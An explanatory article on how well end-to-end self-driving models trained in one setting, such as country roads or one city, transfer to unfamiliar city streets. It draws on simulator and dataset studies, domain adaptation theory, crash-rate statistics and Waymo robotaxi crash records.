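This sum grows roughly as T², and the classical bound is T²ε. At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving takes 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound is then 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes, and the sum above is about 5. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1.

A developer can get close to the lower figure by training the model on the situations it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a method called DAgger that does this. The developer first trains a model on human driving and lets it drive. An expert supplies the correct action for each situation the model got into, including those that followed its mistakes. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model and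 repeats the process. Under suitable conditions, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T. In a racing game, DAgger steered a car better than earlier methods.

This is harder on public roads, because someone has to let an imperfect model drive. The favourable bound also assumes that the car can recover from its mistakes, but it can't recover from hitting a cyclist. In a simulator, developers can easily create examples of recovery. Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, pushed a simulated car off course at random and recorded how an automatic expert steered it back. They point out that doing this on a real road would require dangerous swerving.

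Unfamiliar roads add to the problem because ε is the error rate on the source domain, here country roads. If city streets raise it from 0.001 to 0.01, the favourable estimate for 100 steps rises from 0.1 mistakes to 1. The worst-case bound rises to 100, a mistake at every step, so it guarantees nothing. City streets also leave less room to recover. A half-metre drift that may be harmless on an empty country road can cause a collision beside a row of parked cars.

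### The 2018 tests on country and city roads

An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording of human driving. Each comparison starts from the position the human reached, so the test cannot show how the model's errors compound. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and each action affects the situations it faces next.

The experiment by Bewley and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. The British company Wayve published it as an early demonstration of end-to-end driving. The team trained a lane-following model on steering examples from a cartoon-like simulator and on real road images without steering labels. The model learned to steer and to translate between simulated and real images at the same time. The team then tested it at 10 km/h on a 250-metre private one-lane country road, with no other traffic and a safety driver on board. Steering errors in the table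 are fractions of the maximum steering angle. The balanced error gives straight driving and sharp turns equal weight.

| Steering method | Average error on recordings | Balanced error | Distance per intervention on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Simulator training only | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 m |
| Trained on simulator images translated to look real | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 m |
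| Full method of Bewley and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.087 | None in 3 km |

Driving straight had the lowest average error, because most of the recorded road was nearly straight, yet it needed an intervention every 23 metres. The method with the lowest balanced error went only 28 metres between interventions. The researchers concluded that open-loop scores were only weakly related to performance on the road.

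Three kilometres without an intervention is also a small sample. If interventions occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as about one per kilometre (the upper 95% confidence limit). The 3 km consisted of repeated drives along the same 250 metres, so the result is even weaker evidence about other country roads.

The team also drove on minor roads in Cambridge in sun, cloud and rain, choosing times when there was no other traffic. They report successful lane following but give no distance or intervention rate for these drives. The safety driver had to intervene when the model translated a parked car into footpath.

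The experiment shows that one training method could work on both rural and urban roads when the developer supplied suitable data for each. It did not test moving from country to city. The team built separate simulated worlds for the two kinds of road and does not state that a single trained model drove on both.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

The most direct recent evidence on unfamiliar streets comes from tests between cities. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) took models trained on data from one city and tested them in another without retraining, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. It used nuScenes, a public dataset with about two hours of training data from each of Boston and Singapore. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore.

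In the first test, which was open-loop, an end-to-end planner called LAW had to output the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured the average distance between this path and the human driver's, and the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision. They kept the planner the same but changed the network that turns images into features. The standard version used a Swin Transformer pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. Other versions used I-JEPA, which learns from unlabelled images by predicting the features of hidden parts. The researchers pretrained it on driving images from nuScenes.

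| Image network | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, everyday photographs | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 0.87 m, 0.58% | 1.11 m, 0.62% |
| I-JEPA, driving images, wide format | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 2.50 m, 3.74% | 3.50 m, 6.53% |
| I-JEPA, driving images, square format | 0.63 m, 0.31% | 3.93 m, 3.22% | 0.73 m, 0.46% | 0.62 m, 0.25% |

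When the standard model went from Boston to Singapore, its path error rose almost tenfold and its collision rate about nineteenfold. After one second, the planned position was already 3.55 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 0.28 metres in Boston. Every plan began at the human driver's recorded position, so compounding error did not cause the increase. In a car that followed these plans, errors would also have compounded.

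Driving on the other side of the road can't be the only explanation. When the same model was trained in Singapore and made the opposite switch, from left to right, its path error rose by just 28% and its collisions hardly changed. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that models trained on right-hand traffic degrade more in Singapore, but the two cities also differ in road layout and appearance, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

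The paper presents pretraining on driving images as a way to reduce the gap, and the wide-format model's transfer from Boston to Singapore supports this. However, the same design performed badly when trained in Singapore, even when tested there. The square-format model transferred well to Boston but poorly to Singapore. If pretraining had produced a general understanding of streets, changing the image format should not reverse the direction in which the model transfers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The paper's supplement also contradicts its main results, giving 1.38 metres instead of 0.79 for the wide-format model in Boston.

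It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test city was, because the paper does not state that the researchers left it out of the pretraining images. If they included it, the model had already processed unlabelled images of the streets where they tested it. A developer could also pretrain a model on unlabelled images of a new city before entering it, but the model would then no longer be transferring without local data.

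A second experiment compared four cities using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores it out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road, making progress and driving comfortably. This is closer to a closed-loop test than a simple comparison of paths is, but the model does not drive a whole route. The results below are for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, with a conventionally pretrained image network.

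| Training data (hours) | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (73) | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston (12) | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh (10) | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore (6) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four cities (100) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Traffic keeps to the right in all three American cities, yet models still performed worse when moved from one to another. The model trained in Las Vegas scored 14 points lower on the Boston test and 21 points lower on the Pittsburgh test than the model trained on all four cities.

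The amount of data also mattered. In Pittsburgh and Singapore, the model trained only in Las Vegas scored slightly higher than the model trained locally on far fewer hours of driving. A large dataset from another city can therefore be as useful as a small local one, although both models scored well below the one trained on the combined data. Self-supervised pretraining had mixed effects in this planner but raised scores more consistently in a version without lidar, where the largest average gains in unfamiliar cities were about 3 to 5 points.

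### New towns in a simulator

Simulators let researchers run closed-loop tests on unfamiliar streets without endangering anyone. For *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues trained models in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them in a second town with a different layout and visual style. The training data was 28 hours of driving without other cars or pedestrians. A basic end-to-end model that converted images into steering and throttle completed only a quarter as many trips in the second town as in the first. In cloudy weather after rain, it completed none in either town.

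The same team found a design that transferred much better. Its perception network, trained on real street images, reduced each camera image to a map of "road" and "not road". A separate planner, trained in the simulator, used this map to choose points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller steered towards them. The planner therefore never received the colours, textures and lighting that differed between towns.

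The researchers then put this system on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck, without retraining the planner. It completed all 11 short road-following trials, while the best model working directly from images completed 27%. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 km, it missed 4 of 23 turns and once got stuck on a kerb. A human operator told it where to turn and reset it after missed turns.

This is evidence that modular design can help a planner transfer, but the method works by discarding information. The paper acknowledges that a map of road and non-road omits traffic lights, signs, lane markings and the movement of other road users. A planner for city driving needs all of these, and adding them back would expose it again to many of the differences between country and city.

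In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) tested newer methods. Their models learned by trial and error in two CARLA towns, earning rewards for progress and penalties for leaving the lane or crashing. The researchers then tested them in two others. All drives took place at noon in clear weather, with no other traffic. The figures are averages over five training runs, each with 60 test drives per town.

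| Training method | Trips completed in Town 3 | Trips completed in Town 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| With random changes to brightness, contrast and blur | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| With a penalty for features that reveal the training town | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| Combined method of Khanzada and Kwon | 36.6% | 85.6% |

The combined method penalised town-specific features and trained the model to predict the content of future camera views. It did best in both towns, but failed on almost two thirds of trips in Town 3. These models learned from their own driving, so their training already included situations that followed their mistakes. The results suggest that correcting for compounding error does not by itself prepare a model for new road layouts.

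The absolute figures probably make the task look harder than it was. The model had no instructions about which way to turn, so it could fail at a junction by choosing a road that was safe but off the route. On the other hand, it did not have to yield to anyone, which made the task easier.

The study also shows why a low collision rate can mislead. In Town 3, the standard model had only 0.02 collisions per kilometre but completed only one trip in nineteen. It usually failed by leaving the road, staying in the wrong lane or getting stuck. Another version had no collisions there, but it moved at less than 1 km/h and completed no trips.

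### Benchmark rankings and new surroundings

Developers often choose models by their rank on a public benchmark. Yang and colleagues tested whether such rankings predict behaviour near pedestrians in Singapore. They ranked six models by how often the planned path stayed at least 1.5 seconds from reaching a pedestrian. They then compared this ranking with others using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

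The NAVSIM ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with this measure, and the ranking by path error on nuScenes had a correlation of 0.43. With only six models, these figures are very uncertain. The simpler approach of ranking the models by the same pedestrian measure in Boston did better, with a correlation of 0.77 with the order in Singapore.

This suggests that the benchmarks failed largely because they measured the wrong thing, and not only because the city changed. Yang and colleagues also compared NAVSIM scores on all 783 Singapore test scenes with scores on the 246 that had a pedestrian nearby. Even within one city and dataset, the two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.09). The model ranked first overall fell to fifth near pedestrians, and the third-ranked model fell to last. Most of the variation in the overall score came from whether plans obeyed the road map. An average over country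 roads, where pedestrians are rare, would contain even less information about how a model treats them.

The researchers also registered seven predictions based on 88 Boston images before analysing 148 from Singapore, and four held. The models' ranking by planned distance carried over well, with a correlation of 0.90, but only 60% of individual measurements fell within the ranges estimated in Boston. A small test may therefore help a developer choose between models without giving a reliable figure for how the chosen one will behave.

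Artificially darkening the images shifted every model's planned path more than erasing the pedestrian did. In the darkened scenes, three models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster and to pass closer to the pedestrian. The only model that also used lidar planned to drive 8% slower. These were edited daytime images, so the speeds are not measurements of real night driving, but they show that a change of light can alter a plan even when the pedestrian remains visible. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in about 90% of the darkened images.

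### The case for broad training

Some developers expect these problems to shrink as training data becomes more varied. Tesla sells one driver-assistance system for many kinds of road, and Wayve promotes a general driving model that can be used in new cities without a detailed map of each. This expectation is plausible because a model trained on data from fifty cities must handle many road layouts and local habits, so shortcuts that work in only one place no longer reduce its training loss much.

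The NAVSIM results offer some support, since a model trained on the large Las Vegas dataset did as well in two cities as models trained on small local datasets. The model trained on all four cities did better still, but it had local data from every test city, so its scores do not show how it would drive in a fifth. Müller and colleagues tested actual driving in new places, but with a one-fifth-scale truck and an operator ready to reset it.

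Demonstrations on public roads are harder to assess. A supervising driver can prevent a crash by taking over, so a smooth journey may be due as much to the driver as to the model. To show that a model has transferred to a new city, a developer would need to publish the distance driven there, the number of interventions and the rules for intervening, along with the same information for the same software in a familiar city. It would also need to disclose any local data used in pretraining, including unlabelled video. Without a safety driver, the developer would report crash and stoppage rates instead of interventions, but would still need to compare similar streets and traffic.

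A model trained in fifty cities has already learned to wait at signals and pass double-parked vans, so a fifty-first city mostly changes the details. These tasks are new to a system trained only on country roads, so the city-trained model's success in another city is weak evidence that the country-trained system can drive in any city.

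## How a model's errors become accident risk

Most of a driving model's errors do no harm. The pedestrian it missed was not in the car's way, or the next camera image corrects the mistake, or somebody brakes. To estimate how often an error ends in a crash, one can split the crash rate into three factors:

crash rate = dangerous encounters per km × probability that the system errs in one × probability that nothing else prevents the crash

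A dangerous encounter is a situation that will end in a collision unless the car responds correctly, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb just ahead. The frequency of these encounters measures exposure, or how much the system drives in a given condition. "Nothing else" covers a supervising driver, a separate emergency brake, a cyclist who swerves clear, and the model's own correction half a second later.

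The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. They describe one system, trained on country roads, in two places.

| Invented figures | Country road | City street | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters per 1,000 km | 2 | 100 | 50-fold |
| Probability that the system errs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3-fold |
| Probability that nothing else prevents the crash | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2-fold |
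| Crashes per million km | 0.2 | 60 | 300-fold |

A million kilometres of country road contains 2,000 dangerous encounters. The system errs in 20 of them, and one error in 100 leads to a crash, which gives 0.2 crashes. The same distance in the city contains 100,000 dangerous encounters. The system errs in 3,000 of them, and one error in 50 leads to a crash, which gives 60 crashes. The share of correct responses falls only from 99% in the country to 97% in the city, so a developer who looked only at that share would not expect crashes to rise 300-fold.

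Multiplying averages can also underestimate the crash rate. Suppose half the city encounters are easy, with probabilities of 0.01 for an error and 0.01 for failing to recover, and half are hard, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03. The averages are still 0.03 and 0.02, but the rate is now 80 crashes per million km instead of 60, because errors are more common in the encounters where recovery is less likely. Darkness probably has this effect, because it makes a camera more likely to miss a pedestrian and gives the pedestrian and any supervising driver less warning.

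### How much of the increase the mismatch explains

Much of the 300-fold rise would occur with any system, because cities have more people and leave less room for mistakes. The fair comparison is with a system trained on city data, or a human driver, on the same streets. If a city-trained system erred in 1% of city encounters and recovered no better than the country-trained one, it would have 20 crashes per million km. The mismatch would then account for a tripling, from 20 to 60, and the city for the remaining factor of 100.

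These shares depend on how well a city-trained system could perform. If hidden pedestrians caused even that system to err in 1.5% of encounters, the mismatch would only double the accident rate. If instead city training also taught the system to recover from errors twice as well, the mismatch would raise the accident rate sixfold. The mismatch can also increase the number of dangerous encounters, because passing a row of parked vans at country speed makes an ordinary situation dangerous.

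A simulation study supports the general link between traffic and risk. Anih, Kolekar and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving Environmental Risk Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles From Simulated Trips*, ran two open-source driving systems through 150-second trips in the CARLA simulator. They scored each stretch of road by combining harsh acceleration and braking with how few seconds separated the car from other vehicles. For both systems, the score rose with traffic flow and was high at junctions. The score is a proxy for crashes. The researchers discarded roads where one system crashed by itself in daylight with no traffic, so that system's results describe risk only on roads it could already handle. They list the data's insensitivity to weather and lighting as a deficiency, so the study is weak evidence about night driving.

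### What theory can guarantee about errors in the city

A developer would like to know the error probability in the city without labelling any city images. The best-known theoretical result on this comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian:

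target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

Source error is the share of wrong answers on country roads, and target error is the share in the city.

The divergence compares how often two models disagree in each place. For every pair of models that the developer's training method could have produced, there is a gap between how often they disagree on country images and how often they disagree on city images. Half the divergence is the largest such gap. For example, one detector might rely on a person's outline and another on any upright shape against grass. If they disagree on 1% of country images and 41% of city images, half the divergence is at least 0.40. The developer can hardly tell from the country data which of the two detectors the training has produced.

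The joint error is the lowest total of country error and city error that any single model of the same type can reach. If it is large, no such model does well in both places, and training on country data alone is unlikely to produce a good city model. This can happen when the same image requires different answers, as with turning right at a red light, where the rule in upstate New York differs from the rule in Manhattan. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that removing all divergence between country and city images may therefore not be enough. A variant discussed in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces the joint error with the error that one domain's correct labelling rule would make in the other domain. In the New York case, that is how often the upstate rule gives the wrong answer in Manhattan or how often the Manhattan rule gives the wrong answer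 upstate, whichever is smaller.

The formula follows from adding three bounds. In the city, the trained model's error is at most the best joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate can exceed their disagreement rate on country roads by at most half the divergence. On country roads, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

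Suppose the source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.40 and the joint error is 0.05. The city error is then at most 0.47, but it could be 0.03, as in the invented example, or 0.45. A large bound doesn't prove that the model will fail, because the divergence comes from the worst pair of models and the trained model may behave nothing like either of them. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) interprets the result to mean that a source-trained model generalises less as these terms grow. That is a reasonable expectation, but the inequality only sets an upper limit on the error.

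For a shift as large as country to city, the bound probably doesn't rule out any error rate. Ben-David and colleagues show that a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a separate classifier to tell the two domains apart. If the classifier's average error is *e*, half the divergence is about 1 − 2*e*. Country and city images are easy to tell apart, so *e* might be 0.01, which makes half the divergence 0.98. Adding even small values for the other terms brings the bound to about 1, the highest possible error rate. But a model won't necessarily fail in a new domain just because the two domains are easy to tell apart. People can tell a village lane from a high street at a glance, and they recognise pedestrians in both.

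The full theorem also includes a term that accounts for the limited number of images and grows with the capacity (VC dimension) of the type of model. With a million images from each domain and a capacity of a million, this term alone is about 21. Estimating the joint error usually requires some labelled city data, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

Even a tight bound would cover only the average error over all images. If one city image in 1,000 shows someone stepping into the road, a detector that misses every such person but makes no other mistakes has an average error of 0.1%. The theorem explains how training on country roads can fail to prepare a model for the city, but developers still have to measure the model's errors on city streets, especially in dangerous encounters.

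### Human drivers on the same kinds of road

The fair comparison also requires data on human drivers, which official statistics provide. The British Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives rates for 2024 by type of road. The last column is calculated from its counts.

| Road type, Great Britain, 2024 | Casualties per billion vehicle miles | Deaths per billion vehicle miles | Deaths per 1,000 casualties |
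|---|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | 675 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Rural roads | 287 | 6.3 | 22 |
| Motorways | 72 | 1.3 | 18 |

Per mile, human drivers injure 2.4 times as many people on urban roads as on rural ones but kill a quarter fewer. Scottish data that divides roads by speed limit instead of population shows a similar pattern. According to Transport Scotland's *Reported collisions by road type and severity*, collision rates tend to be higher on roads with limits of up to 40 mph. Its companion table, *Casualties by type of road*, shows that faster roads had 44% of casualties but 69% of deaths in 2025.

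Human drivers also meet far more people in town, yet their casualty rate rises only 2.4 times, compared with 300 times in the example. They presumably offset most of the extra exposure by slowing down and paying attention to different things. The British casualty rates are 0.18 per million kilometres on rural roads and 0.42 on urban ones. If each crash injured one person, the country-trained system in the example would injure people at about the human rate in the country and roughly 140 times the human rate in the city. The city-trained system would also be far worse than a human, so the invented figures should not be taken as a forecast for either system.

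The choice of human baseline affects how safe an automated car looks. NHTSA figures for 2024 put the urban death rate at 0.51 per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.56 in Arizona, so the same car could compare well with human drivers in one state and badly in the other. Crashes with a drunk driver account for 30% of American road deaths, in both rural and urban areas. Excluding those deaths but keeping all the mileage lowers the national urban rate from 1.01 to about 0.70, which is closer to what one might expect of an automated car, since it can't drive drunk.

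Injury rates are less reliable than death rates. The Department for Transport warns that police never learn of a considerable proportion of non-fatal casualties. An operator that reports every injury could therefore look worse than it is when compared with the official rate for human drivers.

There is some evidence on how human drivers cope with moving between country and city. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Your Hometown Influences Your Driving Risk* describes a study by Ilan Shrira and Kenji Noguchi, who used American death certificates from 1990 to 2010 to compare where drivers lived with where they died. Switching between urban and rural surroundings raised the risk of a fatal crash, while visiting another county of the same type made little difference. But urban counties were less dangerous than other counties even for rural drivers, and the switch was a more serious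 problem for city drivers in rural areas.

This is weak support for sending a country-trained system into town. The study counts only drivers who died, so it leaves out any pedestrian a visiting driver killed, and death certificates don't record how far people drove. Rural drivers have also usually been pedestrians, passengers and occasional visitors to towns. Anih and colleagues also say that humans are good at applying their driving skills in new places, while automated vehicles need training data from specific regions.

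### Slower crashes and less protection

Total harm is the crash rate multiplied by the average severity of a crash. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 30 mph it has a quarter of the energy it has at 60 mph. British casualties on urban roads are about a third as likely to die as those on rural roads. If the hypothetical system's crashes followed the same ratio, its 300-fold rise in crashes would mean roughly a 95-fold rise in deaths.

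However, more of the people hit in town have no vehicle around them. In 2024, Britain recorded 409 deaths among 19,176 pedestrian casualties (2.1%) and 692 among 70,089 casualties in cars (1.0%). An injured pedestrian was about twice as likely to die as an injured car occupant, even though most pedestrian casualties occur in towns, where cars are slower. The Department for Transport adds that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists kill very few other road users, so nearly all the danger in these crashes is to people outside the car.

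Crash statistics for human drivers may also underestimate the harm caused by a perception failure. A human driver who notices a pedestrian late usually still brakes. At 50 km/h, braking at 6 metres per second squared over the last 10 metres reduces the impact speed to about 31 km/h and the impact energy to less than 40% of what it would be without braking. A car that never detects the pedestrian doesn't brake. If such failures make up a large share of a system's crashes, its crashes could do more harm on average than those of human drivers on the same street.

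### How an average hides the city

Suppose the invented system drives 95% of its distance in the country and 5% in the city. Its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.2 crashes per million km

The city accounts for 3.0 of those 3.2 crashes, or 94%, so perfect performance on country roads would prevent only 6%. If owners used the system in the city for 10% of their distance, the overall rate would nearly double to 6.2 without any change to the software.

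An average crash rate can also make the safer of two fleets look more dangerous. Suppose a second fleet uses the city-trained system, which has 20 crashes per million km in the city and 0.2 in the country, and drives half its distance in each. Its overall rate is 10.1, three times that of the country-trained fleet, even though it crashes a third as often per km in the city and equally often in the country. A published crash rate therefore means little unless the operator also states how much of the distance was driven in the city and how much at night.

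### What crash-free kilometres can prove

If a self-driving system's crashes happen independently at a rate *r* per kilometre, the probability that it drives *N* kilometres without a crash is e^(−rN). This probability falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so any rate above about 3/*N* would produce a crash-free record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication.

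To claim fewer than 1 crash per million city km, a developer therefore needs 3 million crash-free kilometres in the city. A two-sided 95% interval, described on a University of York page, requires about 3.7 million because it allows only a 2.5% chance of a crash-free record at a rate of 1 crash per million km.

Country kilometres don't count towards this total. If the invented fleet drove 3 million km without a crash, only 150,000 of them would be in the city, and the bound for city driving would be 20 crashes per million km. A system with 10 crashes per million city km, ten times the claimed limit, would have a 22% chance of driving those 150,000 km without a crash. With 5% of its driving in the city, the fleet would have to drive 60 million km in all to cover 3 million city km.

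Rarer outcomes take far more driving to test. To show an injury rate below the British urban figure of 0.42 casualties per million km, a developer would need about 7 million km of city driving without an injury. For deaths, where the urban rate is 2.9 per billion km, the distance is about a billion km. A good system can also easily fail the test. If its true rate is just under 1 crash per million km, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 3 million km without a crash, and a single crash raises the required distance to 4.7 million km. The calculation also assumes that the software and conditions stay the same, so 3 million km driven in daytime can't establish the system's crash rate in the city at night.

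Some statisticians object to ignoring all earlier experience. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst should combine the data with whatever else is known and be "candid" rather than conservative, because a deliberately cautious estimate can distort later decisions. In the simplest Bayesian version, the analyst treats prior knowledge as equivalent to *b* crash-free city kilometres, and the limit becomes 3/(*N* + *b*).

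Driving a million kilometres in the country does show that the brakes work and the computer doesn't freeze, so *b* need not be zero. But its size depends on how much country driving reveals about city driving, which is the question to be answered. If each country kilometre counted as a hundredth of a city one, the 57 million country km in the example would be worth 570,000 city km. If it counted fully, the developer could skip city testing altogether. The choice of weight therefore largely determines the result, and defending that choice would require evidence from city driving.

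Testing the factors separately requires much less driving. Suppose the system makes no error in 10,000 staged city encounters, and none of 1,000 deliberately induced errors leads to a collision. The rule of three then gives upper limits of 0.0003 and 0.003 for the two probabilities. At 100 encounters per 1,000 km, the crash rate is below 0.09 per million km. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying two upper limits is usually too pessimistic, so the calculated limit could usually be even lower. The result holds only if the staged encounters match real ones in kind and frequency, including those the developer did not think of. A developer whose experience comes from country roads is poorly prepared to identify the city encounters that need testing.

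## What crash records and investigations show

Published crash records can't directly show whether a system trained on country roads crashes more often in a city, because developers rarely disclose where they recorded the training data. In the United States, companies that operate automated cars must report crashes to NHTSA, but they can withhold details. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the written crash descriptions and blacked out some completely.

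The cases below are therefore evidence about systems used in new cities or outside the conditions their makers designed them for. A training mismatch may have contributed to some of them, but other explanations are possible. The failure can lie in perception, planning, the operational design domain (ODD) the maker declared, or how the maker enforced it.

### Robotaxi crash rates in four cities

An IIHS preprint by Teoh and colleagues compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report any physical contact, whereas American drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have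 called the police about 159 (22%).

Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison below covers Waymo's 64 qualifying crashes with no human driver in the car and police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas. Both exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate driverless cars.

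| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers looks much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, mostly because the recorded human crash rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix. Arizona's police reports include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which may explain part of the difference. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. Waymo's own crash rate was about 40% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but it had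 so few crashes that the difference could be due to chance.

Austin was the newest of the four cities and the only one where Waymo did no better than human drivers. But that comparison is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. At its Phoenix crash rate, Waymo would have averaged 0.6 crashes over that distance, with about a one in eight chance of two or more.

In its first calendar year of driverless operation in each of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo drove a total of about 765,000 miles. It had two crashes, both in Austin, compared with about one predicted from its rate in the rest of the study. This is too little driving to tell whether a new city raises the risk. Waymo also normally tests with human supervisors in a city before it removes them, so the system already had some local experience.

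Most of the 64 crashes were probably not Waymo's fault. The researchers judged its car to be the main contributor in five and possibly in another five, but they relied on the companies' own descriptions of the crashes. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, though this figure too is based on only two crashes.

The study has the least data on pedestrians and cyclists, the people a country-trained system would be most likely to fail to detect. Waymo had one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data don't show whether it was higher or lower than the human rate. The 68% reduction for all crashes is weak evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, because most of those crashes were between vehicles.

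Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn against treating these shares as relative risks because they had no data on mileage by time of day. Robotaxis may drive more of their miles at night, when people go out to restaurants and bars.

Phoenix still has the best results in later figures. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that robotaxis' advantage over human drivers is largest there. Waymo has also driven the most miles in Phoenix, which fits the idea that local experience helps. But the city's streets, weather and human drivers also differ from those elsewhere, and a ranking of cities can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of experience.

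The measured gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on who counts the crashes. According to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the company reports 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix through December 2025, against 1.98 for an average human driver, a reduction of 71%. Teoh and colleagues, counting only police-reportable crashes through 2024, found 0.25 against 1.33, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's figure for its own cars is more than twice as high as theirs, but the percentage reduction differs less between the two counts than either crash rate does.

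### The rising count in Los Angeles

A city's crash count can rise steeply while the risk per mile falls. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*.

Waymo's mileage grew faster than its reported crashes. It drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024, and its total had reached 67 million by its latest safety report, so it drove roughly 62 million in 2025 and 2026. On these figures, the reported rate fell from about 14 crashes per million miles to between 6 and 7. These rates are rough because the crash and mileage periods end on different days and some crashes may have involved test cars whose miles are missing from the total.

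Some of the fall may also come from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that Waymo's overall rate dropped from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Teoh and colleagues judged only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes serious enough for a police report. If the new threshold had excluded all the others, the rate would have dropped from 57 to about 10 with no improvement in driving. The threshold probably excluded fewer crashes than that, but a graph of reported crashes across 2025 still reflects both safer driving and looser reporting rules.

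The count includes no comparison with human drivers, but Waymo provides one for serious injuries. It estimates that human drivers would have had 11 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 67 million miles in which its cars had none. If that estimate is right, cars that crashed at the human rate would have had none only about once in 60,000 times. The newspaper's 2026 breakdown lists suspected serious injuries in fewer than 1% of 186 crashes, which can only mean one crash. That crash may have happened after Waymo's data ended, and even if it didn't, one is far below 11.

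The Waymo car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes, which is the clearest clue about fault. A stationary car can't have driven into anyone, though it can contribute to a crash by stopping in a bad place. In one case, a truck hit a Waymo from behind at a traffic light. The *Los Angeles Times* also describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

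In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports Waymo's account that the car detected someone and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. At 6 mph, the car had roughly an eighth of its original kinetic energy, and the child suffered minor injuries. If that account is accurate, the car's perception worked once the child came into view. It remains unclear whether the car's planning was at fault for choosing to pass a double-parked car near a school at 17 mph.

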